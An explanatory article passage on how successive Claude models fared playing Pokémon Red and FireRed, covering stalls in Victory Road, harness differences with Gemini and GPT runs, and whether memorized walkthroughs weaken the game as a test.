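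A few simple experiments could distinguish between the two explanations. An engineer could take screenshots from the cave, make copies with the switch edited out, and ask Opus 4.6 in fresh conversations to describe any floor tile that looks different. If it reported an odd tile about equally often in both sets, that would mean it couldn't see the switch. If it reliably picked out the real switches, the problem would be how it interpreted them.

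The engineer could then restart the game from a saved position in two versions. One would outline the tile in a bright colour without saying what it was. The other would leave the picture unchanged but tell Claude that switches look different from the surrounding floor. If only the outline helped, that would suggest Claude had trouble seeing or attending to the tile. If only the hint helped, that would suggest a false belief or a poor plan. It could also help to count how often Claude mentioned the tile in the logs of the original runs before it moved a boulder.

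### Giving up too early and carrying on too long

A stalled player also has to decide when to stop trying, and Claude has both persisted too long and given up too soon. In Mt. Moon, 3.7 Sonnet went back to the same wall for hours. By April 2025, whenever it got stuck in the cave, it instead had a Pokémon called Diglett dig a way out, which put it back at the start. *Research Notes* counted more than 100 of these escapes. In Victory Road, the same move resets the boulder puzzles, so viewers came to dread any Claude that had it.

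Opus 4.5 usually kept trying, more patiently than any human player would have. Viewers repeatedly said its run was over and asked Hershey to step in, but Claude then found the answer by accident. It got out of Silph Co. and the Cinnabar mansion by persisting, which took about 162,000 steps, some 70% of the 230,000 it had taken by the time it was stuck in Victory Road.

Opus 4.7 was quicker to leave. After some difficulty in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, it left to get Flash, which didn't help because the harness marked the walkable squares even in the dark. It also went back and forth between dungeons it could have finished one at a time. Leaving did help in Silph Co., where it had mistaken a door for a conveyor belt and couldn't work out how to use the Card Key. It solved the problem when it came back later, much as Opus 4.5 had with the tree.

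Leaving makes sense when the missing item or information may be somewhere else, or when looking again might correct a false belief. In a boulder puzzle, everything the player needs is already in the room, and leaving only loses the progress made so far. To tell these situations apart, Claude has to know why it is stuck, which its viewers found so difficult to work out.

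## Judging whether a new model is better

Hershey replays the game with each major model Anthropic releases, so his runs are a rough record of about two years of progress. The improvement over the whole period is obvious, but consecutive models are much harder to compare because the harness changed between runs and some of the longest stalls ended by luck.

### The record by model

| Model | When it played | How far it got in Pokémon Red |
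|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.0 Sonnet | 2024 | Never left the hero's house |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June and October 2024 | Left the house; the October version got a first Pokémon and a little further |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | From February 2025 | Three badges in about 35,000 steps |
| Claude Opus 4 | From May 2025 | Reportedly three badges |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Eight badges; stuck in Victory Road at 230,000 steps |
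| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | Eight badges; reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps and stayed there |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | Finished the game in May |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet took roughly 140 hours to earn three badges, more than five times as long as a person needs to finish FireRed.

Opus 4 is the hardest model to judge. Hershey praised it for planning further ahead, citing two days it spent preparing before moving on. But he also reportedly told a *Wired* journalist that it had won no more badges than 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's announcement mentioned a navigation guide that Opus 4 wrote while playing, but gave no badge count. Opus 4 may have planned better without getting further, since careful preparation doesn't help a player who can't find the way forward. The badge count deserves more weight, though, because it doesn't depend on which behaviour a developer chooses to describe.

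Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 got stuck in the same cave with the same number of badges. Measured by steps, Opus 4.6 looks nearly eight times as fast, but that probably exaggerates the difference, because Opus 4.5 spent 162,000 of its steps in two buildings and got out of both more or less by accident. The number of steps an accidental escape takes varies enormously. If Claude had the same small chance of picking up the Card Key at every step and needed 50,000 steps on average, one run in ten would find the key within about 5,300 steps, and one in ten would still be looking after 115,000. Outside the two buildings, Opus 4.5 still took 68,000 steps, more than twice Opus 4.6's total, so the newer model was very likely faster, though one run of each isn't enough to tell by how much.

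### Small gains that tip the balance

Hershey expects agents to become useful suddenly rather than gradually, and his main example is programming. He told MLOps Community that he had long used AI to write code, but had to paste it in and fix it himself. After the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in October 2024, coding agents went from a "cute thing" to something people relied on.

He explains the jump by the time users spend checking the agent's work. If an agent makes one small mistake near the end of a long job, its user has to retrace everything it did to find it, and might almost as well have done the job alone. Once the work is right often enough that the user can usually skip the check, the agent saves nearly all of that time, even if the model has improved only slightly.

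A small improvement at each stage can make a model much more likely to complete a long task. If a job has 20 stages that must all go right, a model that gets each stage right 95% of the time finishes without a mistake 36% of the time. At 99% per stage, it does so 82% of the time. On an exam made up of separate questions, the same improvement would raise the score by four percentage points.

Pokémon works a little differently, because a player can retry nearly everything. A run stops at an obstacle the model almost never gets past, so the result depends heavily on the model's weakest skill. The last two runs fit this well. People who watched both thought Opus 4.7 was only somewhat smarter than Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.7 could see the floor switches in Victory Road, and nothing after them stopped it for long.

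Hershey admitted that his theory explains breakthroughs after they happen better than it predicts them. He had hunches about legal work and spreadsheets, but said that even the companies building the models couldn't tell which release would make a given agent work. The practical advice for engineers is to keep a realistic version of the job at hand and try every new model on it, regardless of its published scores.

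For the same reason, Hershey doubted in April 2025 that Pokémon would stay useful as a test, though he told Engadget that there might also be things he didn't yet understand about what would make the next model good. Two months earlier, he had given a possible win more significance. When The Information asked whether finishing the game would be a sign of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks, he replied that "it would definitely make me question some things". His April guess that a small gain in skill might be enough describes the eventual win better. He doesn't seem to have discussed the question publicly since.

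### Gemini, GPT and the dispute over harnesses

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is nearly the same game as Red, on 2 May 2025, a year before Claude finished a Pokémon game. An independent developer had built the stream, modeling it on Hershey's. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the run took 813 hours, and the developer changed the harness during it as Gemini ran into difficulties. A second run, with a harness that stayed the same throughout, took 406.5 hours. It also used a newer version of the model, so the two runs don't show how much of the time saved came from the harness.

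Gemini's harness gave more help than Claude's. It translated the screen into text using data from the game's memory. It also let Gemini call two more copies of itself, one with instructions for finding paths and one for boulder puzzles. The pathfinding copy could plan routes of 50 moves, and occasionally 150, while Claude's navigator stops at the edge of the screen. Together, the two copies solved the spinning floors of the Team Rocket Hideout, the Safari Zone and the boulders of Victory Road, where Opus 4.6 was later stuck for months.

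Gemini did this reasoning itself, since the helpers were the same model. But the developer decided which problems needed a specialized helper and supplied the map data in a form a language model can use. The developer also tried removing all the pictures for part of the game, and Gemini played about as well without them. Its win therefore gives a good deal of evidence about planning from text but almost no evidence about interpreting images, which was Claude's worst handicap.

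After criticism of this help, the developer had Gemini finish the game again with weaker and weaker harnesses. By about March 2026, a Gemini model had finished Blue without the minimap, the two helpers or the ready-made data on walkable squares. Observers considered that harness comparable to Claude's, although Gemini could still write short programs to find its way. On this evidence, Google's models finished first by about two months, even without the extra help.

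OpenAI's GPT-5 finished a Pokémon game in 6,470 steps, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 35,000 steps to earn three badges. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) argue in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that such runs can't be meaningfully compared. The companies' models played different games with different harnesses and different ways of keeping score. A step may be one button press or a walk across a whole map. The hours a run takes depend on how fast the model produces text, which has little to do with how well it plays.

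Models can rank differently by hours than by steps, even when the harness is the same. Karten and colleagues ran five models through the opening of Pokémon Emerald, a later game, up to the first gym. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, but it took more actions than the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Average human players needed 1 hour 22 minutes.

Some of the apparent differences between companies' models also shrink when the models share a harness. In April 2025, while Gemini's stream was well ahead of Claude's, the programmer in *Research Notes* ran 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on nearly identical software and found no clear winner. Gemini's lead on the streams may have been due to a single tree that blocks the way out of Cerulean City. The programmer suspected that Gemini could see that the tree could be cut down and Claude couldn't. Another observer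 thought that Gemini had memorized where the exit was.

Testing models in the same harness can also be unfair. The programmer had to format the same facts differently for each model, because o3 often overlooked text that Claude read easily. Any harness suits some models better than others, and Hershey built his around Claude.

The cleanest recent comparison counts frames, the individual pictures the game draws, because a frame lasts the same time in any harness. In *SpeedrunBench*, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026) had several models play Pokémon Blue from screenshots until they won the first badge. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 283,474 and xAI's Grok 4.6 477,140, differences that would not show up in a badge count. At the Game Boy's roughly 60 frames a second, the three runs lasted about 45, 79 and 133 minutes of game time. The human record is about 11 minutes.

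### How much of the win belongs to Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 had two new tools for looking at the screen. It could also press more buttons per step than earlier models, so its step count is almost useless for comparison. One viewer guessed that Opus 4.7 had played less efficiently than Opus 4.6 when measured by button presses.

They explain the finish less well. Opus 4.6 spent months in Victory Road, so it is unlikely to have failed for lack of steps, although shorter battles may have helped Opus 4.7 indirectly. The zoom tool is an even weaker explanation, because Opus 4.7 could see the switches without it, and Hershey had removed other help by then.

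Luck also played a part. Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig when its team was full and none of its Pokémon could learn the move. It later threw the item away to make room in its bag, so it could never use Dig to leave Victory Road and reset the boulders. But Opus 4.7 re-solved the same puzzles several times from its notes, so not having Dig would probably have slowed it down but not kept it from finishing the game.

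Opus 4.7 also made mistakes near the end of the game. It took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing one boulder left, although its notes and stored screenshots both showed that a switch lay in that direction. It narrowly lost to its rival in the final battle, then bought healing items and won on a later attempt.

The most serious limitation is that this was one run. In the Emerald tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes to reach the same early milestone with the same harness. Opus 4.7 played a game many times as long, with several places where a model can lose weeks, so another run might go very differently.

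Even so, the better model probably explains most of the progress, because Opus 4.7 showed a skill in the cave that its predecessors had lacked. An engineer could test this fairly cheaply by saving the game at the entrance to Victory Road and letting Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each try it several times, with the old harness and with the new one. If Opus 4.6 got through with the new harness about as often as Opus 4.7, the harness would be the better explanation. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

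### Fable 5 plays from screenshots

A month after Opus 4.7's win, Claude Fable 5 completed FireRed from screenshots alone. Anthropic had removed the tools, which avoided most of the argument about them. This run is stronger evidence about the model than Opus 4.7's win because the software did much less. According to Anthropic, earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with helpful tools. However, the run isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.7's, because the game changed as well as the model and the harness.

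Anthropic didn't say how many steps the run took, what it cost or how many attempts there had been. One completed run shows that Fable 5 can finish the game, but not how often it would succeed.

qingze's independent run in July 2026 supports the claim for the opening of the game. It used a Chinese fan translation and let the game keep running while the model thought. Fable 5 had its first Pokémon after 72 steps, delivered a parcel to Professor Oak by step 278, reached the city with the first gym at step 1,381 and won the badge at step 1,785, for $65.40. By contrast, in an earlier test that also gave models only raw screenshots, the best of them had got through less than 1% of Pokémon Crystal.

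qingze stopped the run at 2,000 steps and estimated that finishing would take tens of thousands of steps and a low four-figure sum. That looks optimistic. Those 2,000 steps had advanced the game's clock by only about 19 minutes. If the whole game takes 25 hours on that clock, the same pace gives roughly 158,000 steps and $5,800, before allowing for the harder caves.

### What the models already know

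qingze was ready to call the replication a simple success until a reading of Fable 5's reasoning turned up something odd. At step 78, Claude wrote in its notes that it would have to collect Oak's Parcel from a shop in the next city. The game did not mention the parcel for another 141 steps. Later, Claude recognized a minor opponent from his opening line and tried to recall which Pokémon he used. It was reading Chinese on the screen, but its notes were full of the English place names.

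The prompt had told Claude in capitals not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games. Such an instruction may help. Gemini's developer told the model to act as someone completely new to the game, and *Gemini 2.5* reports that this may have reduced the model's false statements. But an instruction can't make a model forget the plot. As qingze points out, keeping outside information out of a model's input doesn't remove what the model already knows.

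Knowing the game in advance weakens Pokémon as a test because part of the difficulty of a long task is finding out what to do next. A player who knows that the parcel is coming doesn't have to discover it, or remember an obscure hint until it becomes useful. So we can't judge from a finished game how well the same agent would manage in a company whose procedures nobody has written about online.

Karten and colleagues think models' prior knowledge of Pokémon is a smaller problem than it looks, because knowing facts about the game is very different from turning them into thousands of good decisions. Results so far partly support this view. Claude 3.7 Sonnet knew the gym leaders and their order but won only three badges. Observers also found that the models knew the plot and the rough location of important items, but almost nothing about how to solve individual puzzles. Prior knowledge can even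 mislead a model, as when Gemini mixed up two versions of the game and expected to need tea where the original requires a soft drink.

Memorization therefore weakens claims about what a model could do in an unfamiliar world more than it weakens comparisons between two models that were both trained on the walkthroughs. It also weakens those comparisons if the newer model has memorized the walkthroughs in more detail.

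qingze tried to measure the effect by giving Fable 5 the same harness and Pokémon Crystal, which is set mostly in another region. In 763 steps and three attempts, Claude never got past the first stretch of road. It had some idea of the plot, but much less detail. qingze concluded that Claude's fluency depends on how well it remembers the game. The comparison is suggestive but thin. Claude got stuck looking for a gap in a line of ledges, and in FireRed it had found such a gap by trial and error. That could be a difference in the layout of two roads as easily as a difference in memory.

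### Games that models have not seen

Fujinuma and colleagues made a larger comparison using Tuxemon, a similar open-source game that is much less widely documented. They gave ten models a recording of every button press in a successful run up to the first gym, and 200 turns to shorten it. On Pokémon, no model improved the recording by more than 1%. On Tuxemon, two models improved it by 6.9% and 5.9%, but four never produced a version that still reached the gym. The models' rankings on the two games had a correlation of −0.18, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

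The researchers conclude that results on a famous game don't predict results on an unfamiliar one, but their evidence for this is weak. With only ten models, a correlation of −0.18 could easily arise by chance, and the Pokémon scores were so close together that their order may mean very little. Editing a recording is also a different skill from playing.

ARC-AGI-3 addresses memorization more directly by putting agents into games they have never played and scoring how efficiently they work out the rules. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% when it came out in summer 2026, while the next-best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. The two models scored 61 and 59 on a general index that combines nine tests of economically useful work. The gap on ARC-AGI-3 is the kind that Hershey thought general benchmarks would miss, although nobody has shown that a high score there means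 an agent is more useful.

Even the best of those scores was low, so learning an unfamiliar game efficiently was still hard for a model that could win a Pokémon badge from screenshots. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't replace Pokémon as a test of staying on course for tens of thousands of steps. qingze proposes combining the two by altering the map of a Pokémon game so that the towns and roads no longer match the walkthroughs. A model that relied on its memory would then go the wrong way and have to detect its mistake.
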